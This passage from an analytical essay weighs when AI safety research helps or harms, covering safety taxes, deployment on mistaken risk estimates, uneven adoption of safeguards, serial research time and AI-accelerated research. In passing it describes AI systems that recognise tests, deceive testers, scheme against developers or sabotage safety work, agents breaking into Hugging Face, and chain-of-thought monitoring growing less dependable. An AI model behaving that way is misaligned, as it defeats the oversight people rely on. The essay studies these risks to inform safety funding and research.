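Here θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. It determines the safety tax, which is the extra cost or loss of performance that a developer accepts to make a system safe. If a company doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that each kind of research has diminishing returns. When θ is 2, doubling both lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by 29%. If safety research brought θ down to 0.5, the same doubling would raise those odds by 19%. Methods that still work on stronger models are therefore especially valuable in a race where everyone's compute is growing.

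### Deploying on a mistaken estimate

All these models assume that developers know how risky their systems are, except that Jensen and colleagues allow for mistaken beliefs. In practice, developers have to estimate the risk, and safety research can change their estimate more than it changes the risk itself.

Suppose a developer deploys a system only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. It estimates the risk at 12%, so it waits. The true risk is 20%. Safety research then lowers the true risk to 15% and the estimate to 9%, so the developer deploys the system. The research has made the system safer, but the risk people face from it rises from zero to 15%.

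The starting risk is zero only if nobody else would have deployed the system. Let q be the probability that someone would have deployed it without the research. The expected risk without the research was q × 20%, and the research reduces it if q is above 75%. In a close race, q might well be that high. The effect of the research also depends on the direction of the error. If the developer had instead learned from the research that the true risk was 20%, it would have kept waiting.

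The example also depends on failures that give no early warning. Suppose the developer first uses weaker versions of the system for 200 low-stakes jobs, and a small failure of the same kind occurs in 15% of them. The developer sees about 30 failures instead of the 18 it expected from its 9% estimate, so it has good reason to stop and revise the estimate. But if the dangerous behavior appears only above a certain level of ability, or only when a system can tell that it is no longer in a test, all 200 jobs may go well. Fixing the small failures of weak systems could make things worse, because it would make the products profitable and lead people to trust stronger systems more than they should.

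More safety research is also more likely to help if failures are gradual, because each improvement then reduces the harm even if nobody fully solves the problem. If safety is all or nothing, research that gets most of the way to a solution may greatly reduce the estimated risk but hardly change the true risk.

The computer scientist Wei Dai makes a broader version of this argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). A problem is "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it and are unlikely to allow deployment until someone solves it, as with a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. Illegible problems are too obscure or hard to understand to stop a release. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little or negative value for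 preventing an existential catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Several people who replied to Dai doubted that leaders would delay deployment because of problems they understand. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders would deploy anyway, solving a legible problem makes the system safer without bringing deployment forward. Another commenter was suspicious of any argument against doing something good because other people will respond badly. Dai answered that capability research also does harm only if other people respond badly, for example by deploying a system too early.

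Anthropic's handling of hacking ability in 2026 supports Dai's premise, because its work on classifiers brought forward the public release of a model in the same class as Mythos Preview. Dai's conclusion also requires that the earlier release took away time people needed for a less visible problem, which is much harder to show.

Some safety researchers acknowledge this kind of effect in their own work. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents ways to monitor and adjust a model's internal workings, warns in an assessment of its possible harms that people may worry less about AI that only pretends to be aligned, which may encourage companies or countries to race harder. Misleading claims of progress would add to the problem, and Ren and colleagues advise developers not to claim improved safety unless safety has advanced relative to capability.

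### When only careful companies adopt safeguards

Even a safeguard that works as well as everyone believes can do harm if only some companies use it. An argument from 2026 has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Careful companies improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and regulation, careful companies adopt more of the safeguards that researchers propose.

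Each new safeguard slows careful companies down while reckless companies carry on. Companies that are ahead attract more investment and can use better models in their research, so the gap widens. Eventually a reckless company leads the field.

The first premise is plausible, but followers can also copy a leader's methods, hire away its staff and learn from its products. OpenAI had a model with worrying hacking ability only four months after Anthropic did. So a lead of a few months may not last long enough to grow.

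Some safeguards take time or resources, such as OpenAI's two-week pause in training and its new monitoring. A company that loses 10% of its speed falls a little over a month behind each year, which matters in a close race. But researchers can work on making safeguards less of a burden. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to improve the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them, and it notes that some design choices might improve both safety and performance.

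On the third premise, recklessness matters, but it can change. In the mock race, people who fell behind took more risks, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its own commitment to pause. A careful company that loses ground may become less careful, which would add to the danger the argument describes. A reckless company may feel able to slow down, though, if it has a comfortable lead.

The fourth premise depends on who benefits from the safeguard. Learning from human feedback spread throughout the industry because it made models more useful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes another commercial motive. Businesses that build products on a model bear some of the cost of its errors, so its provider can charge them more for a safer model. Competition among those businesses generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. But the analysis covers only lower-impact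 errors. A customer has much less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack on strangers, so the premise is most convincing for safeguards that are expensive and mainly protect outsiders. Even low-cost safeguards may not be adopted, because developers do not necessarily choose safeguards by how much safety they get for the cost, as Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes.

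Even if all four premises are true, a safeguard increases the overall risk only if the change of leader does more harm than the safeguard does good. Suppose that only the leading company's system can cause a catastrophe, with a probability of 10% if the company is careful and 30% if it is reckless. If there is a 30% chance that a reckless company leads, the overall risk is 16%. A new safeguard halves the careful company's risk to 5%. The overall risk then rises only if the safeguard increases the chance that a reckless company leads from 30% to more than 44%. A cheap safeguard is unlikely to do that, but a series of expensive ones might.

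If only some companies adopt safety methods, that is a better reason to regulate than to oppose safety research, since a rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of being careful. Better research may not end a race by itself. In the two-company model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racing can persist even if safety progresses almost as fast as development does at full speed.

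### Nearly aligned systems

Brian Tomasik thinks that partial success in giving an AI human values could be worse than failure. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he describes "near misses", in which developers get an AI's values almost right and the result is suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI that cares only about making paper clips might kill everyone, but it would have little reason to fill the universe with minds that can suffer. An AI that almost shares human values might create enormous numbers of such minds and treat them terribly because of one mistake in its values.

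Tomasik compares the effect of alignment research to a Laffer curve, which economists use to show that tax revenue may rise and then fall as tax rates increase. Here, suffering might first rise and then fall as research advances. In the following invented example, an unaligned AI causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes 100 and an aligned AI causes none:

| Alignment research | Unaligned | Near miss | Aligned | Expected suffering |
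|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 79% | 1% | 20% | 1.8 |
| More | 47% | 3% | 50% | 3.5 |
| Much more | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% | 0.6 |

The second row has a much better chance of an aligned AI than the first but almost twice the expected suffering. Someone who wants above all to prevent suffering would prefer the first row, while someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and flourish would prefer the second. But even someone focused on preventing suffering should favor more research if it is likely to continue as far as the third row.

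The argument also relies on unaligned AI causing relatively little suffering. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor cast doubt on this in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), arguing that superintelligent AI could cause astronomical suffering but could also help prevent it. If an aligned system would prevent suffering from other sources, giving up on alignment means losing that benefit, which the table leaves out. Raising the suffering from an unaligned AI from 1 unit to 10 brings the total to 8.9 in the first row but only 7.7 in the second, so more research then reduces expected suffering even at the middle stage.

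Another response is to choose research whose failures would be less terrible. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* lists recommending principles for safe AI design as one way to reduce risks of suffering on a vast scale (s-risks). For example, developers could work on making a system accept correction and shutdown before they try to give it a complete set of human values. If they only partly succeeded, people might still be able to switch it off.

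### Which research is most exposed

The riskiest safety project is one that partly fixes a visible fault when that fault is the last thing keeping a careful developer from releasing a powerful system. For example, training may stop an AI agent from misbehaving in tests, but nobody knows whether it changed the agent's goals or only taught it to recognize tests. The developer becomes more confident, even though the remaining failures may come without warning. Companies are more likely to adopt safeguards unevenly when the safeguards are expensive and optional. Attempts to give a system detailed human values carry the highest risk of a near miss, in which the values come out slightly wrong.

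Research that measures danger is less exposed to this problem because it can raise a developer's estimate of the danger as well as lower it, unless it produces a test that can only reassure people. Research that makes an existing safeguard cheaper is also fairly safe, since it gives reckless companies less reason to refuse the safeguard. Protections outside AI companies, such as repairing software flaws and screening orders for dangerous DNA, are probably the least exposed. A developer might still take more risk because of them, but they also protect people from companies that do no safety work.

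A commenter on *When is AI safety research harmful* argued that a research program is often harder to stop than to start, because stopping becomes very hard once people are paid to do the work, especially if outsiders cannot judge its value. The commenter was replying to the view that projects with uncertain effects can be funded anyway because stopping is easier than starting. If stopping is hard, funders have good reason to ask at the start which release a successful result would make possible, and how anyone would find out if the result were wrong.

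## Which safety work must be done early, and which can only be done late?

Funders who have found a good safety project still have to decide when to pay for it. Some safeguards are of little use unless they are ready before a system exists, while engineers can't finish others, or even plan them in detail, until they have the system to work with.

### When a safeguard has to come first

In ordinary engineering, safety often comes second. A company releases a program, its users find the faults, and the company repairs them. This works because the company can make good the damage from each fault and learn from it. Five conditions can upset the arrangement:

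- **Nobody can undo a failure.** An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI leaves no chance to repair the damage and try again.
- **Building the system is dangerous.** OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release.
- **Somebody will not wait.** Once the capability is ready, at least one developer uses it whether or not the safeguard exists.
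- **The safety work needs a lot of serial time.** Serial time is the calendar time that research takes however many people work on it, because each step depends on the last.
- **Developers must choose the design early.** Some safeguards are part of a system's basic design, and adding one later means starting again.

None of these conditions alone means that safety research must finish before capability research. The first comes closest, because if nobody can undo a failure, the safeguard has to be working before the first dangerous use. But if building the system is harmless and everyone will leave it switched off, researchers could do all of the safety work after T_C, the date on which the capability is ready, as in Bostrom's plan to build AGI at once and pause before launch.

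If someone won't wait for the safety research, the deadline moves up to T_C, because the first dangerous use follows as soon as the system works. If building the system could itself cause the disaster, the deadline is earlier still, at the start of training or testing. Safety research therefore has to finish first when failure is irreversible and either someone won't wait or building the system is itself dangerous. If a failure can be undone, people have a chance to learn and recover even after a dangerous test or a rival's early use, though the failure still harms someone.

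When safety work has to start depends on how long it takes in sequence and on when developers make basic design choices. Research that takes L years in sequence and must be ready by date D has to begin by D − L, and more money cannot make up for a later start. If everyone is willing to wait, a late start only postpones the benefits. Similarly, a developer can add a safeguard to the basic design later by discarding the system and rebuilding it. A developer in a race is unlikely to do that, so researchers need to know what to recommend before the design is final.

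The deadline therefore differs by danger. A model that could help someone design a virus harms nobody while it is on a secure server, so its safeguards have to be ready before outsiders could use or steal it. A model with strong hacking ability can do harm during testing, as one did in July 2026, but people recovered and learned from that breach. An AI system that could permanently escape human control meets the first two conditions, and probably the third, so its safeguards have to work before anyone trains it. How early research on those safeguards must start depends on how much of it has to be done in sequence.

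### Research that takes years in sequence

Nate Soares uses invented numbers in *A note about differential technological development* to show why serial time matters. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year jobs that people can do in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that can run at the same time but take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

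On these numbers, 40 competent researchers would finish everything in 25 years. Four would work on the serial pieces, and each of the other 36 would do five parallel jobs in a row. Hiring another thousand people would not get the work done any sooner.

Suppose that AGI is 26 years off and the serial work takes 25 years, so the research will be ready with a year to spare. A new project offers to complete all 900 person-years of parallel work, but its side effects would bring AGI two years closer. AGI would then arrive a year before the serial work is done. Soares calls the loss of those two years a death sentence. The project's high ratio of safety gained to capability advanced is misleading here because the extra safety work does not change T_S, the date on which enough of the safety work is done.

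Soares's conclusion depends on the numbers. The following cases assume that there are enough researchers to finish the parallel work in time:

| AGI arrives in | Longest serial piece | Safety work without the trade | Safety work if AGI comes two years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 years | 25 years | 1 year early | 1 year late |
| 30 years | 25 years | 5 years early | 3 years early |
| 20 years | 25 years | 5 years late | 7 years late |
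| 26 years | 15 years | 11 years early | 9 years early |
| 26 years | 25 years, or 20 with what the project teaches | 1 year early | 4 years early |

Losing two years makes an alignment plan fail only if the plan had less than two years to spare. If part of the plan takes 25 years of serial work and AGI is 20 years away, the plan has already failed, and trading away two more years makes little difference. Anyone who thinks some alignment work takes that long and expects AGI within a few years is in this position. Protecting a year or two of serial time would not be enough, so they would have to delay AGI by decades or find an approach to alignment with fewer consecutive steps.

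The conclusion also fails when researchers are scarce. Twenty researchers would need 50 years to do all 1,000 person-years of work, so if AGI is 40 years off, they will finish 10 years late. Here the same trade lets them finish in time, because it leaves only the serial work, which takes 25 of the remaining 38 years.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 40 years from now. The serial work then has a 75% chance of being ready, which falls to 65% if AGI comes two years sooner. Suppose also that the parallel work has a 50% chance of being ready, independent of the serial work. A project that completes the parallel work but brings AGI two years closer raises the chance that both are ready from 37.5% to 65%. It would lower that chance only if the parallel work was already more than about 87% likely to finish in time. But real projects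 rarely complete everything. If the project raised the parallel work's chance only from 50% to 55%, the chance that both are ready would fall to just under 36%, and the project would not be worth losing two years.

Soares thinks the study of how existing models behave can mostly be done in parallel, since many people can make observations at once. He thinks the search for a theory of minds and goals is mostly serial, with each step depending on earlier ones. In his reading of the history of science, fields often build on subtly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in the old ideas but less attached to them, finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, a few frantic years with thousands of researchers will not be enough. He is therefore more willing to accept capability gains as a side effect of theoretical work than of experiments on current models.

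A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas wartime engineering shows how much adding people can speed up a field. Another commenter replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. A third commenter thought researchers might not need a theory. If they have rough methods that work on current models, they can use those models to improve the methods before anyone builds the next generation. That would replace one 25-year piece of serial work with many short ones, but it requires developers to hold back each new generation until the methods are ready for it.

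Capability research may also have parts that must be done in sequence. Safety work that incidentally speeds up only the parts that can be done in parallel might not bring AGI closer. Soares's model assumes the two years are lost, so its warning applies to projects that actually shorten the time to AGI.

### The risk of starting too soon

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked in 2014 when an hour of work on an existential risk does the most good. His first consideration, which he calls nearsightedness, is a reason to wait, because people see distant dangers poorly. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that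 specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Researchers should find out soon if their field is heading in the wrong direction, before it has trained hundreds of people for the wrong jobs. Skills and efficient organizations are useful for longer if people develop them sooner. Growth compounds, and Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grew too fast might lose its values or collapse. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or give the field academic standing.

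Ord also considered serial time, which he called serial depth and compared to building a skyscraper one story at a time. He was least certain about this factor. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most, while Soares's model includes pieces of work that take 25 years. Most safety research can start shortly before it is needed if Ord's examples are typical, but some of it should have started long ago if Soares is right. Neither measured how long the steps take in alignment research. Funders would learn more from a good history of how fields like cryptography or nuclear safety matured than from either set of numbers.

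After writing the essay, Ord added an argument from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some direct research early. If a danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each extra person's work matters more. Suppose researchers will have done 100 person-years of work if AGI arrives in 10 years and 10,000 if it arrives in 50, and that each doubling of the total lowers the risk by the same amount. Ten extra person-years now would then lower the risk about 95 times as much in the early case as in the late one. Even if the early case has only a 5% chance, it accounts for more than four fifths of the expected benefit.

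Ord's advice depended on when he gave it. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. The decade he wanted to spend mainly on groundwork ended in 2024. By his reasoning, specific technical research should now make up a larger share of the total, especially for anyone who expects AGI before 2040. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for dangers that models already show, such as hacking, but it remains a serious one for research on superintelligence, whose design nobody yet knows.

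### Work that has to wait for the system

Nobody can check a program line by line until someone has written it. Engineers doing this check would ask, for instance, what happens if a line contains a bug or if a cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer's memory. Byrnes, in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, gives this as an example of "endgame safety", the safety work left for the last moments before people run AI powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control, or even for afterwards. He regards such work as unavoidable but objects to two conclusions that people draw from it.

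One argument is that capability research should speed up so that the important endgame safety work can begin sooner. Byrnes replies that the endgame will come anyway. He compares bringing it forward by some years to having every safety researcher hibernate for that long, when they could have worked through those years and then done the endgame work too. A commenter doubted that many people hold the view in this simple form.

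The other conclusion is that funders should save their money for the endgame, because researchers will then know how AGI works and have early versions to test. Byrnes accepts that they will have these advantages, but expects them to be in a hurry, with a less careful developer close behind. They won't be able to hire ten times as many people at short notice without accepting weaker candidates or stopping to train them. If safety depends on complex supporting software, engineers will need time to design and debug it. People will also need time to accept new ideas, sometimes a generation.

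Researchers may also see a problem without knowing how to solve it. For example, they might catch an early AGI deceiving its testers, but their quick fix might only make the system better at hiding the deception. If the real solution is to abandon the design and start again, they will have learned this too late.

So some preparation can come early, even for problems that need a finished system. How much depends on why safety falls behind, and Maxwell's *Three Stories for How AGI Comes Before FAI* describes three possible reasons. FAI stands for "friendly AI", a superintelligent system that does a good job of helping people.

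In the "roadblock" story, safe AI requires some insight that AI in general does not. If the insight applies to any design, researchers can look for it now. But it may concern how to combine particular capability discoveries safely, and then those discoveries have to come first. Maxwell suggests writing contingency plans for this case. For example, researchers could work out how to build a safe system if machines became much better at learning by imitation. Most of the plans will go unused, but having the right one ready could save months when time is shortest.

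In the "security" story, a system has a flaw that nobody notices. Software flaws are often easy to repair once someone finds them, so researchers could draft a checklist of likely flaws in advance, as web security specialists do, and check the system against it once it exists. The entries written early would be partly guesswork.

In the "alchemy" story, developers build AGI from techniques that work for reasons they only later understand, as chemistry came after alchemy. Maxwell's example is batch normalization, which is widely used to speed up neural network training. In a 2017 conference talk, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht complained that researchers knew almost nothing about why it worked so well. If this story is right, the early safety work is to study such components before anything important depends on them, and to favor designs that people can interpret.

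Early results can also go stale. Many safety teams monitor AI agents by reading the reasoning that the models write out, but this safeguard is becoming less dependable, according to UK AI Security Institute tests described in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Staleness raises the risk considerably in Gan's model, and it weakens the case for front-loading safety compute. It also favors early work that depends little on the details of one kind of model, such as securing the computers that developers train on.

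### Has anyone made a technology safe in advance?

A more basic objection to early safety work is that nobody has ever made an important technology safe before it existed. People come to understand inventions by building and using them. To control AGI in advance, researchers would have to know how it forms goals and how it behaves in many different situations. According to this objection, someone who knew that much could surely build it, so safety knowledge can't come first. Two episodes from the history of science test this claim.

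The first began in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, starting a reaction that would burn through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski then demonstrated that it could not happen, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the Trinity test of July 16, 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had been completely certain before the test. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that physicists could not strictly rule ignition out, because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Without that measurement, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin assumed a pessimistically high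 fusion rate in a report they wrote the year after the test. Even at that rate, the hot air lost energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Measurements in the 1950s confirmed that the real rate was lower.

The physicists answered a question about safety before the bomb existed, which is a counterexample to the objection in its absolute form. They could do so because the danger came from a single process and followed from physical laws they mostly knew, so they could make a worst-case assumption where they lacked a measurement. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a trained model's goals will develop. The case is also a poor model of how to decide what risk is acceptable. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million (Horgan gives the figure as one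 in three million). Kent (2003) reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Bethe suspected Compton had made the number up. Kent argues that people should agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in that decision. By July 1945, there was pressure to go ahead, because postponing the test would have sent President Truman into the Potsdam negotiations without knowing whether the United States had a working bomb.

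The second episode concerns recombinant DNA, genetic material joined together from different organisms, which researchers learned to make in the early 1970s. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments, including ones that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert DNA from viruses that cause tumors. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. For the riskier experiments, these included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Such bacteria did not yet exist, so researchers had to create them. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared disasters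 did not occur.

Berg and his colleagues already had the technique, so this case partly supports the objection. They could not have designed weakened bacteria as a safeguard without knowing how the experiments worked. But the safeguards came before the experiments they were designed for, which is all that sequencing requires. The pause may not have prevented any harm, since the dangers turned out to be smaller than people feared. It was also unusually easy to arrange. Only a limited number of laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public funding, and the scientists who wanted to pause were leaders in the field.

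The pause is also evidence that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. In 1974, several laboratories were ready to do the postponed experiments, and they waited. The opposing argument is that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that discoveries come when the groundwork is complete, whatever funders want. If so, extra money for a safeguard will not bring it forward by much. But the laboratories delayed the use of a discovery, even though people might have been unable to delay the discovery itself. The delay lasted only months, so it doesn't show that a field could wait for decades.

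The history suggests that early safety work can help even when it can't guarantee safety. Trinity shows that researchers can sometimes rule out one well-defined disaster in advance, and Asilomar shows that they can sometimes develop safeguards after a discovery but before its most dangerous uses. Neither case gives much reason to expect a complete solution to alignment before anyone knows how to build AGI.

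### Would faster progress now prevent a sudden jump?

If some safety work needs advanced systems, capability research might help by providing them sooner. A more careful argument for hurrying is that holding back capability research while computer chips keep getting cheaper would create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power. If the available computing power doubles every year, a three-year delay would multiply it by eight. When research resumed, developers could apply each new idea with far more computing power than before, and capabilities would leap ahead. Steady progress now would use up the extra power as it appears, giving researchers more time with systems that are advanced enough to learn from but not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

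Whether this helps depends on how much sooner the dangerous systems arrive. Imagine that the first system worth studying is four years away and the first one that could cause a catastrophe is seven years away. Safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk in each year before the first system arrives and 25% in each year after. If the risk starts at 50%, the results are:

| Effect of faster capability research | First system worth studying | First dangerous system | Risk when the dangerous system arrives |
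|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 4 | Year 7 | 17% |
| Both arrive two years sooner | Year 2 | Year 5 | 19% |
| The dangerous system arrives only one year sooner | Year 2 | Year 6 | 14% |
| The dangerous system's date does not change | Year 2 | Year 7 | 11% |

Hurrying lowers the risk here as long as it brings the dangerous system forward by less than about 20 months. If it brings both dates forward equally, researchers lose two years of early work and gain nothing. The table also leaves out serial time. Research that needs seven consecutive years would be ready for a dangerous system in year 7 but not for one in year 6, even though the table shows a lower risk for year 6.

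Advocates of hurrying therefore need a reason to think that their work moves the first date more than the second. One commenter on *A note about differential technological development* thought that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. He suggested lengthening this period by keeping the systems in use close to the limit of what is technically possible. Another commenter asked why such work would not bring superintelligence forward by just as much. The suggestion is most plausible for work that applies well-known methods. Discovering a new method extends what is technically possible, and may bring superintelligence forward as well.

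Byrnes doubts that anyone can predict which obstacle will be overcome last. In one version of the argument, a better understanding of the brain would make a later jump more sudden, so capability research should happen before neuroscience advances. But researchers could just as well need that understanding to begin the gradual phase. Byrnes also thinks there is already more than enough computing power for AGI once someone finds the right method. If so, it is too late to use up the extra power, and faster research only makes the jump come sooner.

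Even a gradual approach helps only if developers use the extra time well. Some capability researchers say they will pause when their systems become dangerous. Soares expects little time to be left by then, because others will be making the same discoveries, companies will have published or failed to protect the key ideas, and excited developers will convince themselves it is fine to continue. But if developers could reliably stop then, they could also stop now, and an agreement that limited the growth of computing power as well as capability research would avoid much of the overhang that pausing research alone creates.

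The argument for hurrying capability research was stronger when safety researchers had little to study. A commenter on *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* accepted that safety research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, but thought the field was very far from that point. The field is probably even further from it now. Researchers in 2026 can study models like Mythos Preview and the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Some questions still require stronger systems, but for many others, safety researchers need more time with the systems they already have.

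## Will AI speed up capability research before safety research?

AI now does a growing share of AI research, so whether capability or safety work finishes first depends partly on which of them AI learns to do first. A short head start could open a large gap. Suppose that in January 2030 a dangerous capability and its safeguard each need ten more years of work at the current pace. AI makes capability research ten times as fast from that month, and does the same for safety research two years later. The capability arrives in January 2031 and the safeguard in October 2032. If we assume a 5% risk of disaster for each month without the safeguard, the chance of disaster during that wait is about two thirds. If AI instead speeds up safety research two years before capability research, the safeguard is ready 21 months before the capability.

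### A forecast for ten research areas

In January 2026, Jan Wehner forecast that most areas of capability research would reach a tenfold speed-up before most areas of safety research. He defined a tenfold speed-up as a field making ten years of progress in one year. He did not predict dates.

Wehner chose five areas from each side and rated them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number means that AI can speed up the area more easily. He combined his own ratings with ones he got from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and gave his own more weight. One factor is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. A scheming AI would have a motive to sabotage safety research in particular. Averaged over each side's five areas, the ratings are:

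| What makes an area easier to speed up | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether work succeeded | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| More need for labor than for compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More routine engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little exposure to scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
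| Plenty of papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.2** | **6.4** |

Agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) scored highest, at 7.3, followed by making training cheaper, at 7.1. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest of the safety areas, at 5.9, and alignment theory came last, at 4.0. The search for better methods of initial training was the only capability area that scored below some of the safety areas, because testing those methods takes so much compute.

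The result depends largely on feedback. An engineer who tries to make training cheaper can measure the saving, but a researcher who tries to make a model honest may not be able to tell whether it has become honest or only better at seeming so. Clear feedback also lets developers use reinforcement learning to train AI to do the work. Removing the feedback factor shrinks the gap between the two averages from 1.24 points to 0.08. The gap disappears if the compute factor's weight is slightly more than doubled, so someone who thinks a shortage of chips will hold back capability research has good reason to reject the forecast.

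One commenter thought Wehner had given scheming too much weight, since there is a substantial chance that the AI systems doing the research will not scheme. Wehner halved the weight and found that his conclusion held even without the factor. The commenter also thought he had underrated task length. To improve a model that can already do a week's work, developers have to test it on tasks at least that long, which makes each experiment slow, whereas many safety questions need only short tests. Wehner had rated safety and capability research almost equal on this factor, so the objection could matter a good deal. But it does not apply to making training cheaper, where the model's abilities stay the same, or to initial training, where developers already have a quick measure of progress.

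Ben West suggested also considering whether a large quantity of mediocre work is useful. A thousand mediocre ideas for initial training are worth little, but a thousand clumsy examples of AI sabotage can help researchers build monitors to catch it. Wehner agreed that this favors some safety areas but did not think it changed the overall order.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and describes it as highly uncertain. The scores rank the areas but don't show how much time will separate them, so a gap of 1.24 points could mean a few weeks or several years. If one new model speeds up every area at once, the ranking will hardly matter.

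### How the safety tax could rise and fall

Owen Cotton-Barratt models how the "safety tax", the amount developers must spend to stay safe, changes as AI becomes more powerful. Improving most technologies, such as solar panels, does little to help people do research or sign treaties. Better AI can help with both, so earlier systems change how hard it is to make later ones safe. The safety tax goes up if AI automates capability research first and down if it automates safety research first.

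The share of effort a developer has to put into safety can change greatly depending on which kind of research AI speeds up more. Suppose a developer needs one unit of safety progress for every three units of capability progress, and a month of work produces the same amount of either. It then has to put 25% of its effort into safety. If AI makes only capability research ten times as productive, the required share rises to 77%, and a developer unwilling to put that much effort into safety has to slow its capability research or accept more risk. If AI makes only safety research ten times as productive, the share falls to 3%. If AI speeds up both equally, the share stays at 25%.

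Cotton-Barratt expects the required tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Counting only risks to humanity's survival, he thinks the tax is low for AI that is about as able as people. Such systems would struggle to build their own power base or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, and one that tried to steer its own developer from within would have to evade people looking for it. He thinks the tax probably falls again once AI is strongly superintelligent, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory of how to supervise and align minds smarter than their supervisors.

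Automation is also likely to be most uneven in the middle period, when AI may be superhuman in some fields and much weaker in others. Before then, people's ability to automate research improves only at human speed, so no field can get far ahead. Afterward, AI can probably automate everything, and progress in each field depends mostly on how much compute people give it. Cotton-Barratt expects capability research to benefit first because it has better metrics, and because recognizing a safer direction may take philosophical skill that capability research doesn't need. He suspects that AI will stop needing metrics once it understands a field deeply enough to judge the work directly.

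A commenter put the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, without special effort, at only 30% to 40%. If the commenter is right, the tax could stay high for longer. The early part of the curve is also open to question, because it depends on developers watching for AI that works against them. In 2026, OpenAI failed to act on warning signs for weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

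If the peak comes in the middle, developers and governments have some time to prepare for it. Cotton-Barratt wants them to lay the political groundwork for a high safety tax later, and to speed up uses of AI that would help people coordinate. He also wants them to continue safety work on early AGI, which would bring the first serious risks.

### Capability research has already sped up

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's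 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

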